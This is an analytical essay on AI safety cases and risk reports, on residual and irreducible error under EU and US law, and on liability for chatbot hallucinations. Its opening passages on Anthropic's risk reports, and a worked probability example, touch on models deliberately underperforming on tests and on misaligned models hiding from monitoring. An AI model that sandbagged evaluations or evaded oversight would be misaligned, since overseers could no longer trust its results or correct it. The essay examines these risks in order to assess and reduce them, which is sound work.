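The evidence comes from tests of what the models can do, observations of how they behave, and the safeguards around them. Anthropic's February report describes automatic monitoring of its coding tool inside the company, checks on proposed code changes, and measures to stop anyone from stealing the models. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, sets out part of the August report's argument, which is that the misalignment Anthropic has observed is concerning but not catastrophic, and that severe misalignment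 nobody has noticed is very unlikely. Four sub-claims support the second point.

The post also identifies two gaps. A model that deliberately does badly on tests is inherently hard to detect. And when Anthropic published the report, it had not yet reviewed the transcripts of a cybersecurity incident involving one of its own models, Mythos 5.

Outsiders have checked some of these arguments. METR, which evaluates AI models, reviewed the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, although it considered several of the supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments. It was confident partly because the public had already used the model for weeks without a major incident.

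That last piece of evidence resembles the Nimrod's 30 years of flying. It is only weak evidence against rare failures or unnoticed sabotage.

METR was more critical of Anthropic's conclusion in February that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research and development was very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. The risk may still have been very low. METR also had access to unpublished material and published both versions of its review (METR, 2026). QinetiQ failed to give the Nimrod this kind of scrutiny.

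Some of Anthropic's safeguards covered less than a reader might have assumed. Three days after publishing the April update, Anthropic clarified that its testers had attacked only one key component of its monitoring system. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports a larger gap, which lasted eleven months before Anthropic disclosed it in August. Any argument that assumed the filters were on would have been wrong for those chats, just as the Nimrod case was wrong about fire suppression.

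Unlike BAE Systems, Anthropic published its problems. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) found Anthropic's August report moderately reassuring because the company disclosed a lot that it did not have to. But the report is 186 pages long, and Haddon-Cave warned that excessive length can hide the main hazards. A short main argument with the details in appendices would suit both the executive who has to accept the risk and the expert who has to check it.

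A company's report on itself also cannot show how it compares with its competitors. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. METR assessed the misalignment risks from AI agents that the four companies used internally during the same month.

### Cases written after the main choices

Feakins and colleagues argue that AI safety cases usually start too late. Clymer et al. focus on the decision to deploy a model, and most later work does too. By then, the developer has chosen the training data, the design and the training methods. Aircraft engines are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout development, and test flights are only one part of the evidence. A developer who only reports finding no problems in a finished model has much weaker evidence of safety.

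The engineer Tim Kelly called the same danger the "apologetic safety case" in 2008. If a company finds a serious hazard after finishing the design, it has to redesign the system at great expense, restrict how people use it, or argue that the problem does not matter, which is the cheapest option.

Feakins and colleagues also think AI developers analyse hazards inconsistently. They ask, for example, whether accidentally training a model towards a goal slightly different from the intended one counts as a hazard only when it could cause billions of dollars in damage, and who decides. They recommend identifying hazards at the start, recording them in a log and updating it until the system is retired. Their outline covers two hazards, deceptive models and help with weapons of mass destruction, with separate controls during development, at deployment and afterwards.

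These criticisms apply less to some of the earlier work. Clymer et al. note that their framework could be adapted to decisions about whether to continue training, and Buhl et al. briefly discuss the rest of a system's life. A safety case for an AI model also has to rely more on tests of the finished product than one for an engine does, because many of the model's capabilities are discovered only after training.

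However, developers know about some hazards before training starts. They can decide then whether to remove texts about dangerous biology from the training data, whereas a safety case written afterwards can only record that decision. The criticism is strongest for known hazards like this one.

The main claim in the outline by Feakins and colleagues is that the system does not lead to catastrophic impact. This does not allow for the residual risk they say always remains. A claim that the risk is controlled to a stated level would fit their argument better.

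### Arguing for safety or reporting on risk

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argues in *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* that requiring people to write a safety case gives them an incentive to look for reasons to think the model is safe. He adds that the company probably would not stop if they could not make the case, so they would be under pressure to make it look as good as possible.

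Greenblatt would rather companies publish a report that compiles the evidence for and against serious risk. It would include incidents, broken commitments, interviews with employees and questions the evidence cannot settle. It would not have to reach a verdict. Experts with no financial ties to the company would review the report and say whether the company had removed anything important before publishing it.

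Greenblatt also discusses a serious objection about the burden of proof. A company that must show its model is safe has a reason to stop if it can't, whereas one that only has to report evidence of risk can avoid looking for any, and the lack of evidence may then look like permission to continue. Greenblatt agrees that the burden should fall on developers, but he expects them to respond with bad safety cases and doubts that exposing a bad case would lead anyone to take strong action. He develops this pessimism in *AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases*. He would still let developers include a safety case in the risk report, where outsiders could criticise it.

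Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case already collects evidence about risk throughout development, so Greenblatt's criticism applies only to bad ones. That is true of safety cases as engineers define them, but the Nimrod team had the same definition and their assumptions still shaped the aircraft's safety case. Greenblatt's point about incentives still applies, whatever the document is called. Anthropic calls its document on Claude Opus 4.6 a risk report, but it "argues that Claude Opus 4.6 does not pose a significant risk" of sabotage, which is the main claim of a safety case.

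Risk reports have a practical advantage because a company can publish them on a regular schedule instead of only when it releases a model. Anthropic's August report disclosed "Model 2", an internal model the company has no plans to release. A rule requiring a safety case only before release would not have covered Model 2.

### Putting numbers on confidence

Most safety cases end with a yes-or-no claim, such as that a model does not pose an unacceptable cyber risk. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, point out that a decision-maker then has to ask how likely the claim is to be true. They apply a method called Assurance 2.0 to an inability argument about cyberattacks, checking whether the argument is logically sound and complete and expressing belief in its main claim as a probability. This could help a developer see which doubts matter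 most and when it has done enough work.

The simplest calculation gives each supporting claim a probability and multiplies them. Suppose a case needs ten claims to be true, and reviewers are 95% confident in each. If the claims are independent, the probability that all ten are true is

$$0.95^{10}\approx 0.60$$

If a safety case rests on ten claims, each judged 95% likely, the probability that all ten are true could be anywhere from 50% to 95%. It is 50% if no two claims can be false at once, and 95% if the claims are all true or all false together. The latter could happen if they all depend on one assumption, such as that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use. Multiplying the claims' probabilities also gives a result that depends on how finely the writers divide the argument. With 20 claims at 95% each, the product is only 36%, even if the evidence has not changed.

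In this example, multiplying can make a good case look weak. When people multiply the probabilities of several things going wrong, it can make a dangerous system look safe. Suppose a developer estimates a 5% chance that its model is severely misaligned, a 10% chance that monitoring misses harmful behaviour and a 10% chance that the behaviour then causes a catastrophe. The product is 0.05%, or one in 2,000. The correct formula is

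$$P(A\text{ and }B\text{ and }C)=P(A)\times P(B\mid A)\times P(C\mid A\text{ and }B)$$

where *A* is misalignment, *B* is a failure of monitoring and *C* is a catastrophe. The second figure therefore has to be the chance that monitoring misses a model that really is misaligned, and such a model may try to hide. If monitoring would miss it 90% of the time and it would then cause a catastrophe half of the time, the risk is 2.25%, which is 45 times as high.

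The argument itself may also be wrong. Suppose a case puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a million, but reviewers see a 1% chance of a serious mistake in the case. If there is a mistake, they think the true risk is one in 100. The overall risk is then

0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0001,

or about one in 10,000. Almost all of it comes from the possible mistake, so the developer would gain more from an independent review than from refining the original estimate. The Nimrod's one-in-a-million figure for fuel leaks needed exactly this kind of check.

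More sophisticated methods of combining evidence may not solve the problem. *Safe AI* (2022) notes that several can give implausible results, including Bayesian networks, which link the probabilities of related claims. It also mentions eliminative induction, in which reviewers list their reasons for doubting a claim and try to remove them one at a time. They might then report removing eight doubts out of ten. This avoids guessing probabilities, but the count gives a trivial doubt the same weight as a fatal one. The count also omits any hazard that nobody thought to list, such as the overflow valve on the Nimrod.

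## How the law treats risk that is said to be unavoidable

A developer may accept a risk in its own safety case, but a regulator or a court can still disagree. Lawmakers and judges are more likely to ask whether the developer could have reduced the risk, whether anybody could have known about it, and who should pay for the harm. Proving that a model will always make some errors does not settle any of these questions, and lawmakers and judges rarely ask whether an error is irreducible in the statistical sense.

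### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act has special rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those that help employers choose between job applicants. The rule on risk management requires the provider (usually the developer) to consider three kinds of measure, according to the European Commission's *Article 9*, which reproduces the rule as amended in July 2026. The examples in the table are made up.

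| Measure | What Article 9 requires | Example for a system that ranks job applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Design and development | Eliminate or reduce risks "in as far as technically feasible" | Retrain the system so that it stops marking people down for parental leave |
| Mitigation and control | Where appropriate, address the risks that remain | Send borderline applications to a recruiter |
| Information and training | Give users the information they need and, where appropriate, training | Tell employers how often the system wrongly rejects qualified people |

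Article 9 separately requires that the residual risk from each hazard, and from the system as a whole, "is judged to be acceptable", so an irreducible error can still be unacceptable. If the system still rejected many qualified applicants after the provider had done everything feasible, the provider could not justify selling it on the ground that nobody knew how to improve it.

Another paragraph limits Article 9 to risks that a provider can reasonably reduce or eliminate through design, development or technical information. A provider could argue that an irreducible error falls outside the rule, but the argument works only if no design, control or information would reduce the harm. Providers can often reduce the harm from an error they cannot prevent, and Article 9 explicitly mentions measures for risks that "cannot be eliminated".

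The Act is less clear about how much a provider has to spend. The Commission's first draft required providers to reduce risks "as far as possible", which, according to *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act*, left no room to consider cost. The final wording does not mention cost either, and a safeguard can be technically feasible even if it is expensive. However, Article 9 also refers to risks that a provider can "reasonably" mitigate and to an "appropriate balance" between measures. *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* connects acceptable residual risk to proportionality and to ALARP. That reading is sensible, but the Act contains no equivalent of the "gross disproportion" test, so a provider and a regulator could disagree about whether a safeguard is required.

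### Who decides what is acceptable

Article 9 does not specify who judges whether a risk is acceptable, and in practice the provider does so first. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, found no official method for calculating risk in the Commission's original impact assessment or its later guidelines. They warn that providers could engage in "risk hacking", avoiding stricter rules by choosing a method that makes a system look less risky.

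The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, and a provider has some choice in how to state each. Suppose a system assesses 500,000 valid benefit claims a year and wrongly rejects one in 10,000. The provider could correctly report a 0.01% chance of harm per claim. It could just as accurately report that about 50 people a year will lose money they are entitled to, and that the chance of this happening to at least one person is almost 100%.

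The way a provider combines probability and severity matters too. Suppose the same system delays 10% of claims by a day. If a delay has a severity of 1 and a wrongful rejection has a severity of 100, multiplying gives

0.1 × 1 = 0.1 for delays, and 0.0001 × 100 = 0.01 for wrongful rejections.

The delays would then look ten times as serious. Gasiola and colleagues argue that the Act instead implies a "severity-first" approach, which would give more attention to the rejections. They acknowledge that the choice of method is political.

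Article 9 requires providers to test high-risk systems against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that they have defined in advance. This is a useful limit, because a provider that set a maximum error rate of 5% could not measure 13% and then declare 13% acceptable. But the Act does not set the thresholds, so a provider that expected 13% could choose 15% from the start.

The Act's high-risk rules do not apply yet. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports that a regulation amending the Act came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of these rules were due to apply. According to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, the rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by other EU safety laws.

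One reason for the delay was a lack of standards. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that lawmakers wanted companies to have the necessary standards and guidelines before the high-risk rules took effect. A harmonised standard translates a legal requirement into technical steps, and a company that follows it is presumed to comply with the law. Without one for risk management, each provider has to choose its own method. Even a finished standard may only describe how to set a limit, since no single error rate would suit both recruitment and medical devices.

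### What the Code of Practice asks of the most capable models

General-purpose models, including those behind chatbots, have separate rules. The Act treats the most capable ones as posing "systemic risk". Their developers can show compliance by following the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) or by other means. The Commission's enforcement powers were due to start on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

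A developer that signs the Code must decide in advance how to judge whether a systemic risk is acceptable. For the main risks, it must define measurable tiers of model capability, including at least one that the model has not reached. It must then explain why using these tiers keeps the risk acceptable.

The developer must also include a safety margin because its assessment may be wrong. The model may become more capable after the tests, the tests may have missed some of its capabilities, or somebody may get around the safeguards. For example, if a filter stopped 99% of dangerous requests in testing, the developer would have to allow for a lower percentage in use.

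If the risk is not acceptable, the developer may not go ahead. It must add safeguards and reassess the risk, and restrict or withdraw the model if necessary. If it does go ahead, it must send the EU's AI Office a detailed justification that states the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. Such a justification is close to a safety case and is the clearest legal expression of the conditional view.

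The Code has the same weakness as Article 9, because developers write their own criteria. They may also express a risk in words such as "moderate" instead of numbers. However, under the Code, adequate safeguards will often have to be at least state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. A developer that called a failure unavoidable after a competitor had largely prevented it would struggle to meet that standard. The Code lists quantitative safety guarantees only as one example of a possible safeguard, alongside filters and training a model to refuse requests.

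### The defence that nobody could have discovered the defect

The AI Act regulates how companies develop and sell AI systems. A person whom a system has injured is more likely to rely on the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which makes manufacturers liable for defective products even if they were not careless. It treats software as a product and covers anything placed on the market after 8 December 2026. (The original date was a day later, but the EU corrected it in May 2026.)

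Suppose a health app's language model recommends a dangerously high dose of a drug to somebody who then becomes seriously ill. The developer may escape liability by proving that, given the "objective state of scientific and technical knowledge", nobody could have discovered the defect. Lawyers call this the development-risk defence.

The defence depends on whether the defect was discoverable, not whether it was preventable. Developers publish hallucination rates and warn users about wrong answers, so they can hardly claim that nobody could have discovered the model's tendency to make them. Arguing that everybody knows language models hallucinate weakens the defence further. The developer might reply that nobody could have predicted the answer to this particular question. That seems unlikely to succeed if the defect is the model's tendency to invent doses, but courts have not yet had a chance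 to decide the point under the new directive.

Not knowing about the defect at launch may not be enough either, because the defence also refers to the period when the product is under the manufacturer's control. For software, that includes any time when the manufacturer can supply updates. If researchers published a new attack in June and the developer left its app unchanged, the developer would probably struggle to use the defence for an injury in September. A manufacturer can use a separate defence if the defect did not exist when the product was released, but not if the defect was caused by the lack of a safety update within the manufacturer's control.

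A developer has a better argument at an earlier stage, when the court decides whether the product is defective. A product is defective only if it lacks the safety that the law requires or that people are entitled to expect, and nobody is entitled to expect a perfect chatbot. The release of a better product does not by itself make an older one defective. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including the instructions, the foreseeable use and the needs of the intended users. A clear warning could therefore help the developer of a general chatbot, but it would probably help less if the developer marketed an app specifically for advice about doses. The developer cannot use a contract to exclude its liability to the injured person in either case.

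The injured person normally has to prove the defect, but the directive makes this easier. A court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, which might include internal test results, and must presume a defect if the developer does not comply. The court must also presume a defect if the product breaches a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm. Once Article 9 applies, a provider that ignores it could therefore find it harder to defend itself. The developer can try to rebut either presumption.

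Member states may remove the development-risk defence. They can keep existing laws that do so if they notify the Commission by 9 December 2026. They can also introduce new ones for specific categories of product if these are proportionate and serve the public interest. A country could, for example, make manufacturers of medical AI liable even for defects that nobody could have discovered.

The directive covers only some kinds of harm, mainly death, injury, damage to private property and the loss of personal data files. Someone who loses a job because a chatbot invented a criminal record for them gets no compensation under it unless they also suffer medically recognised psychological harm or other covered damage.

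### "Unavoidably unsafe" products in American law

American law has a rule for products that nobody can make safe. It appears in comment k to section 402A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, published in 1965. The Restatement is a summary of the law by the American Law Institute that courts often follow but do not have to. Comment k describes "unavoidably unsafe products" and gives the rabies vaccine as an example. The vaccine could cause severe side effects, but the disease was almost always fatal. Under comment k, such a product is not defective if its benefits justify the risk and the manufacturer has prepared it properly and supplied a proper warning.

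A developer might want to describe a language model as unavoidably unsafe too, but courts have applied comment k mainly to medical products. The comparison is also weak because a patient bitten by a rabid dog in 1965 had no safer alternative to the vaccine, while a person who wants an email summarised can use an agent that loses its web access before it reads the email. This is safer even if the agent's model remains vulnerable to prompt injection.

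The Restatement (Third), published in 1998, makes this comparison central. A design is defective if a "reasonable alternative design" would have reduced the foreseeable risk and the product is not reasonably safe without it. The alternative does not have to remove the risk completely. In the health app, it might be a model that declines to recommend a dose when it is unsure, or ordinary software that blocks any dose above the maximum in a medical database. The court would also consider what the alternative costs and how much it reduces the product's usefulness.

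This test comes close to separating unaddressed risk from irreducible error, but the injured person usually has to prove that the alternative existed, whereas under ALARP the company has to justify leaving a safeguard out. This matters for AI because the developer has most of the evidence about which safeguards it tried. Some states use other tests, such as whether a product is as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect. American courts are still deciding when a chatbot counts as a product.

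### Knowing that a model makes mistakes

Most of the early lawsuits over hallucinations concern reputation, so courts have decided them under defamation law. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit. ChatGPT produced a false summary in which the lawsuit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling money. Riehl realised within 90 minutes that this was wrong, but Walters sued.

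A court in the US state of Georgia ruled for OpenAI in May 2025. Tedone (2026), in *One year on, what Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations*, identifies three independent reasons for the ruling: a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the statement as fact, Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault, and he had no damages to recover.

The finding on fault is the most relevant to claims that errors are unavoidable. Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent because it released ChatGPT knowing that it would hallucinate. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, on Eric Goldman's blog, quotes the court's reply that under such a rule a developer, however careful, "could not operate a large language model like ChatGPT at all". That rule would impose strict liability, which does not depend on whether the developer was negligent.

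The court did not decide that hallucinations are unavoidable or that OpenAI had done everything it reasonably could. Walters had offered no evidence of what a careful company would have done differently. A future claimant might be able to show, for example, that a competitor had a much lower hallucination rate at the time or that the developer had tested a safeguard and left it out.

The court also relied on OpenAI's expert, who called the company's efforts to prevent such errors "industry-leading". Walters did not contradict this. Goldman points out on his blog that a company as large as OpenAI effectively sets the industry's standard, so it will probably always meet that standard. Comparing a company with its competitors also cannot reveal a risk that the whole industry has neglected. An American federal appeals court recognised this problem in the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, when it held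 the owners of two tugboats liable for not equipping them with working radios that would have warned of a storm, although most other owners did not provide radios either.

Other claimants have more evidence of harm than Walters did. Quinn Emanuel's *Defamation in the AI Era* describes a lawsuit against Google by Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company. Google's AI Overview, the summary that appears above search results, allegedly stated that the state's attorney general had sued Wolf River. Wolf River says customers cancelled contracts, and it is seeking more than $100 million. In January 2026 a federal court sent the case back to state court without deciding whether Google was liable.

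### What changes after a warning

Knowing that models make mistakes is different from knowing about a particular mistake. Robert Starbuck, an American activist, alleges that Google's AI models falsely linked him to sexual assault, a shooting and other crimes. He says he complained publicly in 2023 and 2024, then wrote to Google twice in the summer of 2025. All 22 statements in his lawsuit came after those letters.

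In July 2026 a Delaware judge refused to dismiss *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026). Google had relied on *Walters* and on its own warnings to users. The judge replied that the Georgia court decided *Walters* only after both sides had gathered evidence, whereas nobody had yet established which warnings users saw in this case. Starbuck's argument also differed from Walters's, because he claimed that Google knew about the problem and did nothing.

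Starbuck could still lose despite the ruling. At this stage Judge Adams had to assume that Starbuck's allegations were true and decide only whether the case could succeed. Adams therefore even accepted an AI model's statement that it had given false information about Starbuck to 2,843,917 users, though that statement may well be another hallucination. To win, Starbuck, as a public figure, will have to prove that the people responsible at Google knew the statements about him were false or recklessly ignored the possibility.

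A warning also mattered in Germany, where two related publishing companies sued Google over AI Overviews that linked them to subscription scams. They complained to Google on 2 February 2026 by email and through its online form. Google replied to the form three weeks later, asking for more information. By then a similar overview had appeared.

The regional court in Munich, LG München I (2026), ruled mostly for the publishers on 28 May. It ordered Google not to repeat most of the disputed claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) describes the falsehood as ordinary but the court's theory of liability as unusual. The court treated the overview as Google's own statement, not as a list of other people's statements, so Google could not rely on the legal protections for search engines.

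Google argued that liability of this kind would make AI in search impossible. The court answered that Google had neither explained nor substantiated this claim. It also found that Google could check an overview by comparing it with the web pages it was based on. None of the linked pages connected the publishers with the other companies named in the overview, so a comparison could have exposed the error. In statistical terms, the inputs contained the information needed to avoid the error.

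This does not prove that Google could check every overview reliably before anybody sees it. But Google could have checked this one after the publishers complained, and the court noted that it had not. The court also rejected the argument that users can follow the links and check for themselves, observing that an overview would be much less useful if everybody had to do so.

The Munich ruling is compatible with *Walters* because the claimants sought different remedies. Walters sought damages, which required proof of fault, while the publishers sought an order for Google to stop, which does not require fault under German law. A company can therefore be blameless for an error and still have a duty not to repeat it. Security Management reports that Google planned to appeal, so the decision may not stand.

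### When a company cannot correct its system

Companies have also tried to avoid responsibility for what their chatbots tell people. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a passenger asked the airline's chatbot about discounts for people travelling after a death in the family. The chatbot wrongly told him that he could apply after the flight. Air Canada argued, in effect, that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and that the correct rule was on another page of its website.

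In February 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia rejected both arguments and ordered the airline to pay about C$812. It held that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that a customer has no reason to check one part of a company's website against another. The airline could have avoided the error without a better chatbot by linking to the correct page instead of letting the chatbot describe the rule. The decision does not bind other courts, and the conversation took place in 2022, so the case provides little information about today's language models.

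Data protection law gives people a right to have inaccurate information about them corrected. In April 2024 the Austrian privacy group noyb complained to the Austrian regulator that ChatGPT kept giving a wrong date of birth for a public figure. According to noyb, OpenAI replied that it could not correct the date and could only block answers about the person, which would also block accurate information. A second complaint, filed in Norway in March 2025, concerned a man whom ChatGPT had falsely described as the murderer of two of his children.

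According to noyb, a company should not use a system to produce information about people if the system cannot do so accurately. This reverses the usual argument by treating a failure that nobody can fix as a reason to restrict the system. A complete ban would go further than necessary if the model could learn to decline questions about private individuals or look up the answer in a reliable source.

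The complaints are allegations, not rulings. But in a May 2024 report on its investigations into ChatGPT, a task force of EU data protection regulators took the preliminary view that a company cannot use "technical impossibility" as an excuse for breaking data protection law.

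## How regulators can tell irreducible risk from unaddressed risk

A regulator that rejects "technical impossibility" as an excuse still needs to know whether the claim is true, because the right remedy depends on it. If a better model would prevent the failure, the regulator can tell the developer to build one. If no model could prevent it with the current inputs, the regulator has to ask for different inputs, a narrower use or a safeguard around the model.

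Some published proposals already include questions about this distinction. In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with a bank to turn the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems into 488 questions about tools that rank job applicants. One asks the provider to explain, for each risk it cannot eliminate, why "elimination is not reasonably feasible". Others cover the alternatives the provider considered, the error thresholds it set and what would trigger a new review.

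A full set of answers could easily hide the important one. To test a claim that a risk is unavoidable, a regulator could start with six questions:

| Question | Evidence to ask for |
|---|---|
| What does the developer hold fixed when it calls the risk irreducible? | The inputs, the task and the cases the system must answer, with a reason for each |
| How often does the system fail, and how badly? | Failure rates with margins of error, for each affected group and each kind of harm |
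| Would abstention, a narrower task or a different surrounding system remove the failure? | Trials of the system with each change |
| What does the best comparable system achieve? | Results for several systems on the same cases, which none of the developers has seen |
| What would further reduction cost? | A price and an expected effect for each measure the developer rejected |
| When will somebody review the claim? | A date, and a list of events that would bring it forward |

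A company that builds its product on another developer's closed model may be unable to answer a regulator's questions. Punzi and colleagues point out that the AI Act entitles regulators to the model's full technical documentation, but gives companies that build on the model only a shorter version. The two companies are supposed to fill the gap by contract, but the EU's AI Office has not yet published the template terms that the Act encourages it to write. A regulator may therefore have to ask the model's developer some of the questions directly.

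### A triage tool that fails one group more often

Suppose a hospital uses an AI tool to decide which emergency patients a doctor should see urgently. The tool reads a nurse's notes and the patient's pulse and temperature, and it must classify every patient. It misclassifies 8% of patients who speak the local language and 18% of those who do not. The developer says the gap is unavoidable because the notes on the second group contain less information.

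That could be partly right. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, split the gap between two groups' error rates into differences in noise (*N*), bias (*B*) and variance (*V*):

$$\Gamma=\big|(N_0-N_1)+(B_0-B_1)+(V_0-V_1)\big|$$

Better training can shrink the differences in bias and variance, but shrinking the difference in noise requires new measurements. Chen and colleagues also prove that when the noise differs, any model that closes the gap using the same inputs must do worse than the best possible model. A regulator that simply ordered equal error rates might therefore get a tool that was worse for local speakers and no better for anyone else.

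Errors also differ in how much harm they do. Suppose 20% of the patients in each group are urgent:

| Per 1,000 patients | Speak the language | Need an interpreter |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent, and marked urgent | 180 | 140 |
| Urgent, but missed | 20 | 60 |
| Not urgent, but marked urgent | 60 | 120 |
| Not urgent, and left to wait | 740 | 680 |

A needless alarm takes up some of a doctor's time, but a missed patient may die. The tool misses urgent patients three times as often in the second group, so comparing overall error rates understates the gap between the groups.

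The hospital also needs to test enough patients from each group. If it had tested only 100 patients who need an interpreter, 18 errors would be compatible with a true error rate from about 11% to 27%. With 4,000 patients and the same observed rate, the range narrows to about 17% to 19%.

To find out how much of the error comes from a shortage of data, the developer can retrain the tool on smaller samples. Chen and colleagues found that error rates usually follow a curve of the form

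$$\mathrm{error}(n)=\alpha\,n^{-\beta}+\delta$$

where *n* is the number of training cases from the group. Suppose the tool's error rate for patients who need an interpreter is 27% with 400 training cases, 22% with 900 and 18% with all 2,500. These results fit a curve with α = 3, β = 0.5 and δ = 0.12, which predicts an error rate of 15% with 10,000 cases. More data would never bring it below 12%.

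Even 12% might not be irreducible, since δ includes any bias in this type of model as well as noise. Chen and colleagues warn that δ is hard to estimate from a limited sample. The forecast for 10,000 cases is more reliable because it requires much less extrapolation.

Suppose another company's tool, which was trained on 10,000 such patients, uses the same inputs and errs on 15% of the same test patients. The irreducible error cannot be higher than 15%, apart from the test's margin of error, so about three of the first tool's 18 percentage points of error were avoidable. The comparison does not show that 15% is the lowest achievable rate, because a third tool might reach 13%.

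### What the hospital would have to do

The hospital sees 5,000 patients a year who need an interpreter, so the tool misses 300 urgent cases among them. The table shows four possible measures with made-up costs. Each row adds a measure to those above it.

| Measure | Urgent patients missed per year | Extra cost per year | Cost per missed patient avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 300 | – | – |
| A nurse rechecks the quarter of cases where the tool is least confident | 150 | £12,500 | £83 |
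| A telephone interpreter helps the nurse take notes | 90 | £100,000 | £1,667 |
| The developer trains the tool on 7,500 more patients | 75 | £30,000 | £2,000 |
| A doctor sees every patient on arrival | 60 | £750,000 | £50,000 |

Suppose missing an urgent patient does £10,000 of harm on average, and the regulator considers a cost grossly disproportionate if it is more than three times the benefit. The hospital would then be expected to spend up to £30,000 per missed case avoided. The first three measures cost well below that limit, and the fourth costs more. So 225 of the 300 missed cases were unaddressed risk. A doctor on arrival would catch 15 of the other 75, so those 15 are not irreducible, but the hospital has a good reason not to pay for that.

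The developer was right that the notes contained less information, but the hospital could improve them. *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023) describes noise as a feature of how people collect data, not of how a model learns from it. The hospital controls the two most effective measures, so the regulator would have to address the hospital as well as the developer.

The conclusion is provisional, so the regulator could review it after a year, or sooner if a rival tool does clearly better, the hospital starts recording something new at check-in, or a missed patient dies. Punzi and colleagues ask providers to justify how often they repeat their risk assessment. For language models the interval should probably be short, because hallucination rates can change a lot from one model to the next.

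### Looking for a better alternative

If no rival system exists, or its owner won't let anybody test it, the developer can still compare its system with others it could have built. Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* that almost any prediction task has many equally accurate models, which make mistakes about different people.

For example, suppose five women and five men apply for a loan, and three in each group would repay it. One model wrongly rejects two of the women who would repay and makes no other mistakes, so it approves one woman and three men. Another wrongly rejects one woman and one man, so it approves two of each. Both models are 80% accurate. A lender that had built only the first might believe that it could not reach 80% accuracy without approving fewer women than men.

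The online lender Upstart let an independent monitor look for alternatives to its model, which approved significantly fewer Black applicants than white ones. The monitor tried different combinations of inputs and adjusted the model's settings. Black and colleagues report that this fairly limited search found models that performed about as well with a smaller gap in approvals. They add that a search may achieve little when a model already makes few errors, because there are fewer mistakes to redistribute.

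Computational difficulty is a poor excuse for not searching for a less discriminatory model. Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024) prove in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* that finding such a model at a given quality is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast in every case. But they also show that this difficulty is unlikely to matter much in practice. When they generated alternative models at random, some had smaller gaps between groups on new data, sometimes with no loss of performance.

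Laufer and colleagues also show why a better score does not always prove that a better alternative existed. A rule could approve only the past applicants who repaid their loans, then approve every future applicant. It would be perfectly accurate on the old data and treat all groups equally on the new data, but no lender could use it. A regulator can catch such rules by keeping a set of test cases secret. A court usually has no unseen data, so Laufer and colleagues say it has to judge whether an alternative is reasonable, partly by whether the alternative is much more complex than the original model.

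Some gaps will remain even after a good search for ways to close them. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Discrimination* (2023) distinguishes between discrimination that comes from the data and discrimination that comes from the choice of method. In an experiment where the researchers knew exactly how the data was generated, the best existing methods removed nearly all of the second kind. A developer that had already used such methods would have a strong case for changing the data rather than the model.

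### Who should have to prove it

American discrimination law has changed who must show whether a better alternative exists. Black and colleagues describe how several courts in the early 1970s required employers to show that no acceptable alternative had less effect on a disadvantaged group. In 1975 the Supreme Court described a procedure in which the employer justifies its practice and the worker may then point to an alternative. Congress later adopted a version of this procedure. The US housing department chose a similar rule in 2013, partly because it does not require either side to "prove a negative".

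Nobody can prove that no better model exists, but a developer can show that it looked for one. Black and colleagues would require a company to show that it searched reasonably, and the claimant could still point to an alternative that the search missed. This division of work seems right because the developer has the data and already compares many models for accuracy. Its records would also show whether it had found a better model and rejected it. *Operational Agency* (2026) similarly argues that a developer with safety logs and risk assessments has a duty to act on them.

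The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is inconclusive. Let *p* be the probability that a system's risk is unacceptable, *H* the loss from allowing an unacceptable system and *B* the loss from blocking an acceptable one. Allowing the system then has an expected loss of *pH*, and blocking it has an expected loss of (1 − *p*)*B*. The regulator should allow it only if

$$p<\frac{B}{B+H}$$

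If the two losses are equal, the regulator can allow any system that is more likely acceptable than not. If wrongly allowing the system is 99 times worse than wrongly blocking it, *p* has to be below 1%, and it makes sense for the developer to supply the evidence before anyone uses the system.

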